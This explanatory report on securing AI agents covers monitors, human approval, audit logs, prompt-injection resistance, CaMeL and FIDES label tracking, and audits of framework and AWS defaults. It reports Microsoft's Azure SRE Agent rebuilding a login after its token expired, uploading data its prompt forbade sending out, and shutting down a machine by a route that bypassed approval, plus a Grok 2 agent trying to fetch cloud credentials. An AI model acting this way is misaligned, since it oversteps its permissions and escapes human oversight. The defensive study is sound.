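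The other safeguard, Sentry, is an optional monitor on a separate processor. Nvidia (2026) places this processor on the machine's only path to the model, so an agent that takes over the machine still can't switch the monitor off. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that Sentry can isolate such an agent within milliseconds. Sentry is useful protection against an escape, but a run of sixty $90 refunds wouldn't trigger it unless the shop had also written a rule against them.

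### What Microsoft changed in its own agent

*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes a year of running Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In the first design, the harness, tools, credentials and model-written code were all on one machine, and some of the limits existed only in the prompt.

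Several incidents changed their minds, and none involved an attacker. When its GitHub token expired during an early test, the agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for later use. Another time, it needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for it, so it uploaded the image to a free text-recognition website. The upload went through because the network allowed it, even though the agent's prompt prohibited sending such data out.

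In the most serious case, the agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent recalled an earlier shutdown that had been safe, and went ahead. It had permission to shut the machine down, so neither a sandbox nor a better credential would have prevented this. Microsoft had an approval policy, but the agent reached the machine by a route that bypassed it.

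Microsoft moved the model's code and tools into a microVM for each agent and kept the harness and policy in a runtime that this code can't reach. Its new credential proxy limits each placeholder to one tool call, one destination and one operation. The user's role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available before the model starts reasoning, so someone with few rights can't use an administrator's rights through the shared agent.

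Under Microsoft's current rule for actions, the agent reads freely, a person approves every change, and the system blocks all deletions. This takes away much of the agent's independence. Restarting a disposable test machine, for example, requires the same approval as restarting a critical database. Mehta and Agarwal admit that if people have to approve every meaningful action, they are still operating the system "one click at a time". They give no figures for the delay or the staff time.

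The team is building a separate guard to recover some of that independence. It scores each action by the operation, its target and the evidence for it. Low-risk actions would go ahead, while those with a critical target or missing evidence would wait for a person's approval. In the shutdown case, two checks were missing, so the guard should have stopped the agent. Microsoft can supply the general part of this judgment because it knows what a shutdown does, but only the customer knows which machines can safely go offline.

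Customers may not get all the settings Mehta and Agarwal describe. Their August 2026 article says the sandbox blocks outbound connections by default, but Microsoft's documentation from June listed "Unrestricted" as the default network mode and recommended it only for short-term development and tests. Microsoft may have changed the default in between.

### Human approval

To get approval for a tool call, the framework pauses before the call, saves the agent's state, shows a person the tool's name and arguments, and resumes once that person has answered. An answer may take hours, so the saved state should survive a restart. None of this depends on what the agent is for, and most builders would rather not write it themselves.

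The call that runs must be the one the person approved. *Agent Permission Gates Research*, a set of notes on coding agents, identifies the gap between preview, approval and execution as a risk. If the agent can still change the amount after an employee approves a €120 refund, the employee may not have approved the amount paid. The framework should therefore store the approved call and run it unchanged. The refund service should check again that nobody has refunded the order in the meantime.

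Approval doesn't replace a sandbox. Some previews show a short command, and the employee can't easily tell everything it will do. According to the same notes, a confirmation dialog can't stop an approved Python command from reading unrelated files.

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is running. They say that asking a coding agent to reorganise one part of a program can trigger dozens of approval requests. Developers then either approve without reading or choose "always allow", which permanently widens the agent's permissions. They found no system with a principled way to narrow those permissions again.

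This account of approval fatigue is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues wrote a position paper and didn't measure how often people approve harmful agent actions. Their most striking figure, that users click through over 90% of certain browser warnings, comes from older research on a different task. They also treat the popularity of approval buttons as a sign that they work, but a supplier might add one mainly because it is easy to build and shifts the blame to the user.

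AWS also warns that when people have to approve every action, they start approving by reflex, and the liability falls on staff "placed in a position to fail". It recommends reserving approval for actions with serious consequences and moving other actions to later review as the agent builds a good record. If the record gets worse, the company should bring approval back.

But AWS includes financial transactions among the serious actions, and every refund is a financial transaction. Suppose the shop issues 300 refunds a day and an employee needs two minutes to check each one, including any photograph of the damage. Checking them all would take ten hours. If only the 15 refunds above €100 need approval, checking takes half an hour. A supplier can't choose that threshold, because it depends on what a wrong refund costs the shop and how much staff time it can spare.

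Software can also decide which calls need a person's approval. Wang and colleagues report that no production system screened actions by risk in April. That finding may already be out of date, because by August Microsoft was citing Claude Code's "auto mode" as an example of software that classifies each action before it runs unattended. A classifier can reduce the number of approval requests, but if it misjudges a risky call, the call can skip human review without anyone noticing. The shop should keep its fixed limits on whatever the classifier lets through.

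The approval mechanism passes the four tests for mostly the same reasons as the enforcement point. The agent must not be able to approve its own request, and an agent without an approval step still appears to work. Suppliers should therefore build in the ability to pause the agent, display the request and resume the agent, and should store the decision outside the agent's process. They should also separate the right to request an action from the right to approve it, as Microsoft does with separate roles in Azure SRE Agent.

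The builder should choose which actions need approval, because the choice varies between applications and depends on knowledge of the business. Until the builder has chosen, the safest default is to require approval for every call that changes something. That default will quickly become annoying, which is tolerable if it leads the builder to decide which actions need approval. It does harm if the easiest way to stop the requests is a permanent "always allow", so suppliers should offer permissions that cover one type of action and expire.

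### Records

If a customer disputes a refund three weeks later, the shop has to reconstruct what happened. Microsoft says a platform should be able to identify, for every action with consequences, who asked for it, what the agent did, what it touched, what data it carried, which evidence supported it and whose authority it used. A useful record for the shop also includes the rule that allowed the call, the name of anyone who approved it and the payment provider's response.

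The record should include refused calls too. One refused request for a $5,000 refund may be a typing error, but forty refusals in an hour suggest that someone is testing the limits.

An agent that can edit its own records can hide a mistake or an attack. AWS compares this to letting employees edit their own audit logs. It can happen by accident, for example when a script that clears old files also deletes the records. The log should therefore be outside the sandbox, and the agent's code should have no permission to change it. The log's entries should come from the gateway or the runtime, because if the only record of a refund is the agent's own description, a hijacked agent can write a false one.

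Suppliers already record a good deal of agent activity. AgentCore sends policy decisions to CloudWatch, AWS's logging service, once a builder attaches its policy engine in enforce mode. OpenShell records every connection it allows or refuses, along with the destination, the program responsible and the reason, according to Nvidia's *OpenShell*. Microsoft's *Security Overview* says that Azure SRE Agent sends activity data to the customer's monitoring service and keeps a history of tool calls with summarised results, but discards the raw results of queries.

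Discarding raw results can hide the cause of an incident, because a summary may leave out the hostile text in a log file that misled the agent. But keeping everything creates a second copy of customers' data, and sometimes of their passwords. In another of Microsoft's incidents, the agent copied a credential from a customer's code into its report and stored it in memory, along with a reminder not to use it. The secret was then in two places that nobody would think to check when replacing old credentials. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model reads it.

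No infrastructure log fully records a refund. The gateway may record that it allowed a $90 refund, but if the payment provider's confirmation arrives late, the agent may send the request again. Only the shop's payment records show whether the customer received $90 or $180. The builder has to give each refund a reference number and include it in the tool call, the approval and the payment, so that someone can match the entries later.

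The basic log passes all four tests. The agent must not control it, every application needs one, and a runtime can record calls and decisions without application-specific code. A gap is very hard to notice, because nobody reads most logs until something goes wrong. Runtimes should therefore record every attempted call and every decision by default, in a store that the agent's code can't alter. Frameworks can also record the steps between calls, but records they write from inside the agent's process are less trustworthy as evidence.

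The builder decides what to add and leave out, since these choices depend on the business. The shop might keep refund amounts and approvals for several years for its accountant, and delete customers' emails and photographs once the dispute period ends.

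## Can protection against prompt injection be built in?

The shop's agent has to read email from strangers, and some of that email may contain instructions meant for the model. Suppliers offer three kinds of protection. Model developers train their models to ignore such instructions. Classifiers, which are usually small models, screen text for these instructions. Some agents are designed to limit what a stranger's text can influence, on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey it.

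### Models that resist

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, which hide instructions in third-party content, up from 96.23%. The failure rate thus fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra also withstood 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. But GPT-Red helped to train the model as well as test it, so a different attacker may succeed more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

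Anthropic also publishes attack success rates for repeated attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes its results for Claude Opus 5. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. On the same benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

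The success rate of prompt injection also depends on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A team choosing a model for a mailbox agent therefore learns little from success rates measured on coding tasks.

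In the best published result, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But with 129 scenarios, that result is still statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of similar ones.

### What retries do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At Astra's 0.21%, that chance is 19%, and it reaches 50% after about 330 attempts. An attacker could make that many attempts, because emails cost almost nothing to send and the shop answers thousands a day.

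Real attempts aren't independent. The table compares published results with what the formula predicts from the rate for one attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others from Schneier.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
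| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The formula overstates the risk, probably because a model that resists one attempt in a given situation tends to resist similar ones. The measured attack success rates still climb steeply, from about one in twenty to nearly two in three for Opus 4.5.

A shop can make retries harder by blocking a sender whose emails keep triggering refused tool calls. But an attacker can test emails on a private copy of the agent, built on the same public model, and send the shop only one that worked. A network block doesn't have this weakness, because it refuses every connection to a forbidden address, no matter how many times the attacker tries.

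Tests with a fixed list of attacks also tend to overstate how well a defence works. Many published defences gave less protection when researchers let the attacker study them and adapt. *AutoDojo* (2026) therefore adds generated attacks to a fixed set. A buyer should ask which kind of test produced a supplier's figure, and how many attempts the attacker had.

### Classifiers

A classifier adds a second model that the attacker must get past. AWS sells one as part of Bedrock Guardrails but describes it as a complement to fixed controls outside the agent.

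Good safeguards around a model can make attacks much less likely to succeed. Anthropic tested browser agents against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. With Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of all attacks succeeded. Anthropic's older safeguards reduced this to 7.6%, and its improved ones to 1.4%. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports a drop from 31.5% to 0.5% per attempt. These figures measure the model and its safeguards together, so they don't show how often a classifier on its own would miss an attack.

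Safeguards helped less against a persistent attacker in the computer-use tests of Opus 4.6. After 200 attempts, the attack success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

A classifier also raises false alarms. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested models that checked an agent's screen for hostile content. Checking for a narrow class of content raised few false alarms but missed other attacks, while broader checks led the agent to complete noticeably fewer legitimate tasks. The shop would have the same difficulty, because a customer who writes "please refund both orders and email me when it's done" is giving instructions too. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), the underlying problem is that harm can come from what a text influences, even if nothing in the text looks wrong.

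### CaMeL: a plan that strangers can't rewrite

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, controls that influence directly. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called it a break with two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". CaMeL builds on a two-model design that Willison had proposed earlier.

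*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a privileged model receives only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. This model never reads the emails or web pages that the program will process. A quarantined model reads them, but it has no tools and can only return values in a form the program expects. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.

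In the shop, the trusted request would be the owner's standing instruction to settle complaints about broken goods. The plan might look like this:

```
email = read_next_complaint()
claim = ask_quarantined_model("Which order? How many broken?", email)
order = look_up_order(claim.order_number)
amount = order.price * claim.broken / order.items
refund(order.id, amount)
```

If the email contains hidden instructions to refund ten orders to another account, the program cannot carry them out, because it has one refund step and no field for an account number. The hostile text may influence the quarantined model's output, but that output can only be an order number and a count.

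An attacker can still misuse those two values by supplying a neighbour's order number or claiming that all six glasses broke. Separating the two models protects the choice of actions, but not the data those actions use.

CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and who may read it. Values calculated from others inherit their labels. The price comes from the shop's database, but the email determined which order the program looked up, so the refund amount also carries the email's label.

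Just before each tool call, the interpreter passes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels to a policy, a Python function that allows or refuses the call. Every refund depends on an email, so the shop can't ban all payments that do. Its policy could, for example, let an email determine the order and the count if the order belongs to a customer whose identity the shop has verified and the refund doesn't exceed what that customer paid.

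This policy applies to one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. The check can reject a plan that takes a serious step without first getting approval, and show the model which path through the plan's code failed so that it can write a better plan. The check simplifies loops to keep the analysis manageable, so it will also reject some safe plans.

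### The price in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. Researchers add hidden attacks to these tasks, then count how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on the full set. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, while some succeeded against SecureClaw's own design. But when there were no attacks, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's design.

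*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reran it, with similar results. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent using the model MiMo-v2.5. Separating the two models therefore provides only partial protection without the policies.

Both reruns come from people proposing rival designs, and *SecureClaw* used an adapter to connect CaMeL to the benchmark, so the set-up may account for part of the loss. CaMeL is sensitive to set-up because its planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed these format descriptions to complete a reasonable number of tasks, and describes writing them as a modest,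 one-time job for each set of tools.

Better descriptions can't help with every task. If a user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, nobody can plan the steps without reading the file. In two trials without policy checks, the planner in *The LLMbda Calculus* wrote a program that carried out whatever instructions the file contained. This completed the task but also let the attacks through.

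No system of labels can resolve every case. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a document that an attacker wrote, the payment is both what the user asked for and what the attacker wanted. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independent systems left much the same few cases unresolved, and interprets them as a limit of the approach rather than a flaw in one design. The shop faces such a case when a customer lies about broken glasses, because labels can show that the claim came from the customer but not whether it is true.

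### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which uses similar labels but lets the agent plan one step at a time. Each piece of data has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of permitted readers. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any source was, and only people permitted to read every source may read the result.

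In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him confidential sales figures, and Marco has asked about them. The reader list is {Alex, Priya} for Priya's email and {Alex, Marco} for Marco's. A reply based on both has the reader list {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own, and the rule prevents a leak even without an attack.

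FIDES also keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, which receives only a variable name in its place. If the plan depends on something in the text, a quarantined model without tools can answer a question about it in a restricted format. For example, it can return only yes or no to the question "Does this email ask for a meeting?" That answer is too short to carry an instruction, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it, although an attacker can still make the answer wrong.

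Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed cases the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks and none against FIDES with them. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack. Its last column gives the share of tasks whose steps depend on data the agent has not yet read.

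| Setting | Basic agent | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The 8% increase in completed tasks reported in the paper's summary is relative to a basic agent under the same policies. Across the four settings, FIDES completes an average of 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Much of this loss is intentional, since many banking tasks tell the agent to follow a file's instructions. Some of it comes from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Current models are stronger still, so these figures probably overstate the loss a team would see today.

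The zero also calls for caution because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Their labels relied on knowing where every attack would come from, which a shop does not know. Their result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often builders will get the labels right.

Running costs vary widely. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the tokens (the units of text that suppliers charge for) used by an unprotected agent. The FIDES version added 29.6 times because it sent the full history back to the planner at every step.

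### Labels in a shipping framework

At least one widely available framework now includes this kind of tracking. Microsoft announced FIDES as part of Microsoft Agent Framework in May 2026 (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*). The feature is experimental, and the builder has to turn it on. The framework then carries labels from one tool call to the next and checks them before a sensitive tool runs. It can block a forbidden call or ask a person to approve it. Microsoft also has experimental support for some tools in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. GitHub's MCP server can attach labels to its results.

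If a builder forgets to label a tool, the framework wrongly defaults to treating its output as trusted and public. The agent still works normally, so nobody notices that it treats a stranger's text as the company's own. Microsoft acknowledges the problem and has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted.

The framework hides untrusted text from the main model by default. If the builder turns that off, one customer email makes the rest of the run untrusted, so every refund then violates a policy that requires trusted input. With approval turned on, an employee would have to confirm all 300 refunds a day.

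### Mechanism and meaning

There is a strong case for building label tracking into the framework, because labels work only if every part of the agent preserves them. Each tool has to pass them from its inputs to its results, the harness has to carry them to the next call, and the policy check has to read them. Memory has to store them too, because an agent that saves a note from a hostile email may read it again next week. A builder who adds labels to a finished agent has to change all these parts, and one tool that returns unlabelled text can make an attacker's words look trustworthy.

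The same applies between agents. If the emailed payment request in the earlier example had kept its label, the finance agent's policy could have blocked it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to several agents because protecting each one separately leaves the messages between them unrestricted.

But the framework can't determine what deserves trust. GitHub's server labels files from private repositories as trusted, which suits a company where only employees write to them, but not one whose staff paste customers' bug reports into them. Customers write the delivery notes in the shop's order database, so not everything in it can be trusted. Which data may influence which actions also depends on the application. A customer's email may influence the number of glasses in a refund claim but never the account that receives the money.

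Suppliers can still provide cautious default labels. Microsoft suggests deriving them from the descriptions MCP tools already carry. Results from a tool that reaches the open web would be labelled untrusted, and results from a tool that requires a login would be labelled private. The builder then relaxes individual labels where the business needs it. This step is the hard part, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the field still lacks principled rules for doing it safely.

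A team with a narrow task may not need label tracking. Willison quotes a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that recommends designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. The shop could have a programmer write the five-line plan above once. A model would fill in only the order number and the count, and the refund service would check both. This agent couldn't handle an unusual complaint, but it could pass one to an employee.

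### Where each kind of protection belongs

The model's developer has to build in resistance to injected instructions, because application builders can't add it with a prompt and can rarely afford to train a model for it. It should be on in every model sold for agents. Developers should publish how often injection attacks succeed in each type of use, for one attempt and for many, with and without safeguards. Builders should choose a model that does well on the relevant kind of task. Since the attack success rate is never reliably zero, no one should give an agent a dangerous permission just because its model resists well.

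Runtimes and model services should supply classifiers and turn them on by default. Most applications need to catch similar hostile text, and a missing classifier is hard to notice because the agent handles ordinary emails normally without it. Builders should be able to adjust a classifier or turn it off for particular sources, since an agent that analyses hostile emails for a security team would otherwise trigger it constantly. Builders should also decide what happens to flagged text. The shop can send a flagged email to an employee, so a false alarm does little harm.

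For designs that track where data came from, the framework should provide the mechanism and the application builder should write the labels and policies. Frameworks shouldn't enforce strict policies on every agent by default, because the loss in completed tasks is still too large. They could carry labels by default, since recording an origin doesn't block anything, and treat every unlabelled source as untrusted. They should enforce the labels first on tools that spend money, delete data or send it outside the company. Microsoft already tells developers that they are responsible for validating inputs and securing data flows, which is much easier if the framework tracks where each input came from.

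## What happens when builders rely on the defaults?

Suppose the shop's developer installs a popular framework, follows a cloud provider's quick-start guide and changes none of the settings. If the agent then receives a hostile email, its only protection is whatever the framework and cloud provider turn on by default. Researchers have checked some of these defaults in public code, specifications and running services.

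### What frameworks leave out

Dantuluri and Sundi start from the assumption that an attacker fully controls what the model writes. In their August 2026 paper, Dantuluri and Sundi ask whether the rest of the system would still keep the agent within the rights that someone delegated to it. They consider four threats:

- a confused deputy, which uses its legitimate rights for the attacker's purpose
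- a stolen token, which the attacker uses from somewhere else
- an agent that injected text leads to obtain or use rights its task doesn't need
- a compromised sub-agent that holds more authority than its job requires

They derived eight requirements from these and checked MCP and three frameworks against them. The frameworks are LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen; the last two specialise in teams of agents. For the LangGraph check, they ran a real agent program with a fixed script in place of the model, and the framework executed calls outside the agent's task. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they read the code that executes tools, and for MCP, they read the July 2026 version of its authorization specification.

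None of the three frameworks met any of the requirements by default. MCP met one in full and several in part, but the paper's two tables of MCP ratings differ on three requirements.

| Requirement | MCP, rated among frameworks | MCP, rated among standards |
|---|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person | Partial | Partial |
| Rights that only narrow when passed on | Absent | Absent |
| Tokens bound to one program | Partial | Partial |
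| Short-lived credentials | Met | Met |
| Automatic replacement of keys | Partial | Absent |
| Revocation that takes effect promptly | Partial | Absent |
| Complete, tamper-evident records | Absent | Partial |
| Decisions made outside the model | Partial | Partial |

The disagreements don't affect the main finding, because in both tables MCP doesn't narrow an agent's rights when the agent delegates work. But they show that the ratings involve a good deal of judgment.

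The frameworks' score of zero out of eight is also less bad than it sounds, because several of the requirements concern issuing, binding and replacing credentials, which is the runtime's job. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system. The more serious gaps are those a framework could help fill, for example by checking each call in ordinary code and requesting narrower rights when one agent calls another.

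Dantuluri and Sundi cite Mellafe Zuvic's June 2026 audit as independent support for their findings. The two studies overlap only on LangChain and LangGraph, so each of the other frameworks has had only one audit. Mellafe Zuvic also examined LlamaIndex, which checks that the tool the model named exists and then calls it with whatever values the model supplied. If the tool doesn't exist, the framework returns an error message to the model but raises no security alert, although repeated requests for missing tools could be a sign of an attack.

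The third system in that audit, Stripe's Agent Toolkit, connects agents to the payment company's services. A builder can limit which operations the toolkit offers and what its API key permits. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, currency and customer that the model chose. Mellafe Zuvic examined only public code, and Stripe's servers may run further checks.

Both papers offer a fix for the gap they report. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product that controls agents' access, and Mellafe Zuvic has published a free gate. But the frameworks' code is public and both papers name the versions they examined, so readers can check the finding.

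Neither audit shows how builders use these systems in practice. A field study cited by Dantuluri and Sundi comes closer. Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 7,973 live MCP servers and found that over 40% offered their tools without authentication. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. MCP makes authorization optional, so the first finding is consistent with many builders skipping optional steps. However, some of the servers without authentication probably offer only public information and don't need a login.

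### A broker between agents and tools

Dantuluri and Sundi also wrote a broker, about 160 lines of Python, to close the gap. When one agent delegates work to another, the broker issues a short-lived token with narrower rights, bound to the receiving agent's identity. It checks that token before every tool call.

In 2,000 random scenarios where all agents shared one broad token, a compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 possible actions. With a broker that issues narrower tokens, it could perform an average of 1.5. The broker took about 2.6 microseconds to make each decision and about 5.4 microseconds to issue a narrower token.

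The contrast between 8,100 and 1.5 is less impressive than it looks, because Dantuluri and Sundi designed the shared-token system themselves and gave its token access to everything, while 1.5 is the average size of the tasks they gave to sub-agents. The more useful result is that what a sub-agent can access depends on its task, not on the size of the company's systems. If the shop adds a payroll database next year, the sub-agent that looks up orders still can't open it.

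In a further test, the broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Random forgeries have practically no chance against a sound cryptographic signature, so this mainly confirms that the code has no gross mistake. One attack succeeded, as Dantuluri and Sundi expected. An attacker who can impersonate the program a token belongs to can use that token, so the broker is only as reliable as the identity system it depends on.

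Their claim that the broker blocks confused deputies holds only when the agent tries to exceed its narrowed grant, because the broker checks only the agent's rights. If the shop's refund agent may refund up to €100 and a hostile email tricks it into paying an undeserved €90, the broker will allow the refund.

These tests didn't use a live model. Dantuluri and Sundi haven't yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks, and they haven't released its code. Even so, speed is a poor reason to leave such a check out. A separate broker would add a network trip to those 2.6 microseconds, but a model call takes hundreds of milliseconds or longer.

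### What refusal rates measure

An earlier paper, *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (Nguyen and Husain, 2025), compared two of the same frameworks, AutoGen and CrewAI, by using each to build a university information service. Each version had seven agents that looked up information such as grades, account balances and course registrations. Nguyen and Husain tried 13 attacks on each version with each of five models, for a total of 130 cases. The AutoGen agents refused 34 of 65 attacks (52.3%), while the CrewAI agents refused 20 of 65 (30.8%).

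Dantuluri and Sundi found no such difference, since neither framework met any of their requirements. Both results can be right, because Nguyen and Husain measured how the models behaved. They counted an attack as successful if the agent tried to carry it out, even if a safeguard outside the agent blocked it, and as refused if the agent declined, claimed to lack the ability, or went round in circles. A system could therefore have a 0% refusal rate even if it blocked every forbidden call from outside the agent, or a 100% refusal rate with no safeguards if its model was cautious enough.

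The count has other weaknesses. One of the 13 "attacks" was a baseline request for legitimate student data, so an agent that wrongly refused it got a better security score. AutoGen had 14 more refusals than CrewAI, but six of those came from one model, Grok 2, which refused eight attacks with AutoGen and two with CrewAI. With 13 cases for each pairing of model and framework, chance could also explain part of the gap.

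Nguyen and Husain suggest that AutoGen did better because its agents explicitly hand over the conversation with its full history, which gives the next agent a chance to detect that something is wrong. In CrewAI, a coordinator assigns subtasks and often rephrases them. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test these features separately.

The choice of model can matter more than the framework. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tried 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant with few security constraints of its own, using six models. Depending on the model, OpenClaw resisted between 17% and 83% of the attacks, a range three times as wide as the gap between AutoGen and CrewAI. Adding a layer of detection rules and human approval raised the highest score to 92%, but the lowest only to 19%.

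Refusals prevent harm by stopping a dangerous call before it happens, but a builder can't tell from a refusal rate what will happen when the model doesn't refuse. In one of Nguyen and Husain's cases, Grok 2 on CrewAI wrote and ran code that tried to fetch credentials from Google's cloud. The attempt failed only because the test wasn't running on Google's cloud.

### A role that covered the whole account

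A default can also grant an agent far more access than it needs. AWS's AgentCore starter toolkit deploys an agent with a few commands. It sets up the runtime, a memory store for conversations, a repository for the agent's container image (a package of its code and files) and a role (the agent's permissions within AWS).

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the generated role covered resources across the customer's whole AWS account. The table applies Unit 42's findings to the shop, assuming the shop runs its email agent and a finance agent in the same account.

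| Permission | Extent | Risk if someone hijacks the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read and change stored conversations | Every agent's memory | It could read or falsify the finance agent's history |
| Run code in a code interpreter | Every interpreter in the account | It could use an interpreter with wider rights than its own |
| Download container images | Every repository, including those of unrelated software | It could copy the shop's source code and settings |
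| Start other agents | Every agent on the runtime | It could give the finance agent a task |

AgentCore runs these agents in separate microVMs by default, but this strong isolation doesn't help here. The hijacked agent's role allows it to request its neighbours' data from AWS without breaking out of its microVM.

Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS in November 2025 and published it on 8 April 2026, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*. AWS replied that the generated roles don't follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". AWS also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing. Unit 42 doesn't report any change to the roles.

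The role may have been broader still at some point. BeyondTrust (2026), which sells access controls, says the toolkit's default role also grants full access to the account's DynamoDB databases and stored secrets, and read access to all its S3 storage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* gives the same list, but it was reporting on BeyondTrust's research. Unit 42 doesn't mention these permissions, and the two companies may have looked at different versions.

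Developers could still install the toolkit in May 2026, although AWS's *A starter toolkit for using Bedrock AgentCore* recommends the newer AgentCore CLI. As of June, the toolkit still created a role whenever the developer didn't supply one, according to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*. The policy documented there is much narrower than the one Unit 42 found. It gives no access to memory or code interpreters, but it lets the agent download images from every repository in the account. AWS also shows a production version that allows image downloads only from the agent's own repository.

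By December 2026, AWS had limited the sample role in *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* so that an agent can request identity tokens only under names that begin with its own. The sample still covers every container repository. The role a tool generates can differ from the documented sample, so a builder has to check the actual role in their own account.

In its security guidance, AWS takes the opposite approach to the toolkit, telling customers to start an agent's role with no permissions and add only what each task requires. It also recommends a permission boundary, which caps what a role can do even if someone later widens its policy.

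### A mode called "Sandbox"

A setting's name can also mislead builders. AgentCore's Code Interpreter, the tool that runs code for agents, has three network modes. Public mode has no restrictions, and VPC mode puts the code in a private network that the customer controls. AWS advertised the third, Sandbox mode, as "complete isolation with no external access", but BeyondTrust found that data could still leave.

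| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the problem to AWS |
| 4 September 2025 | AWS reproduces it |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deploys a first fix |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS decides to change the mode's description and not to repair it |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS closes the gap |

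More than seven months passed between the report and the repair. During that time, a customer who had chosen Sandbox mode because of its original description had no reason to reread the page, and so would have missed the correction.

AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected". It had also rated the problem's severity 7.5 out of 10. Both can be true, because a supplier can intend a behaviour that turns out to be dangerous. But a builder who reads "complete isolation" needs to know what the service does, whether or not the supplier intended it.

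BeyondTrust praised the interpreter's microVMs, so the isolation between machines was sound even though the network isolation wasn't. "Sandbox" can describe either kind of isolation, so a builder who hears that a sandbox is strong may assume that both are.

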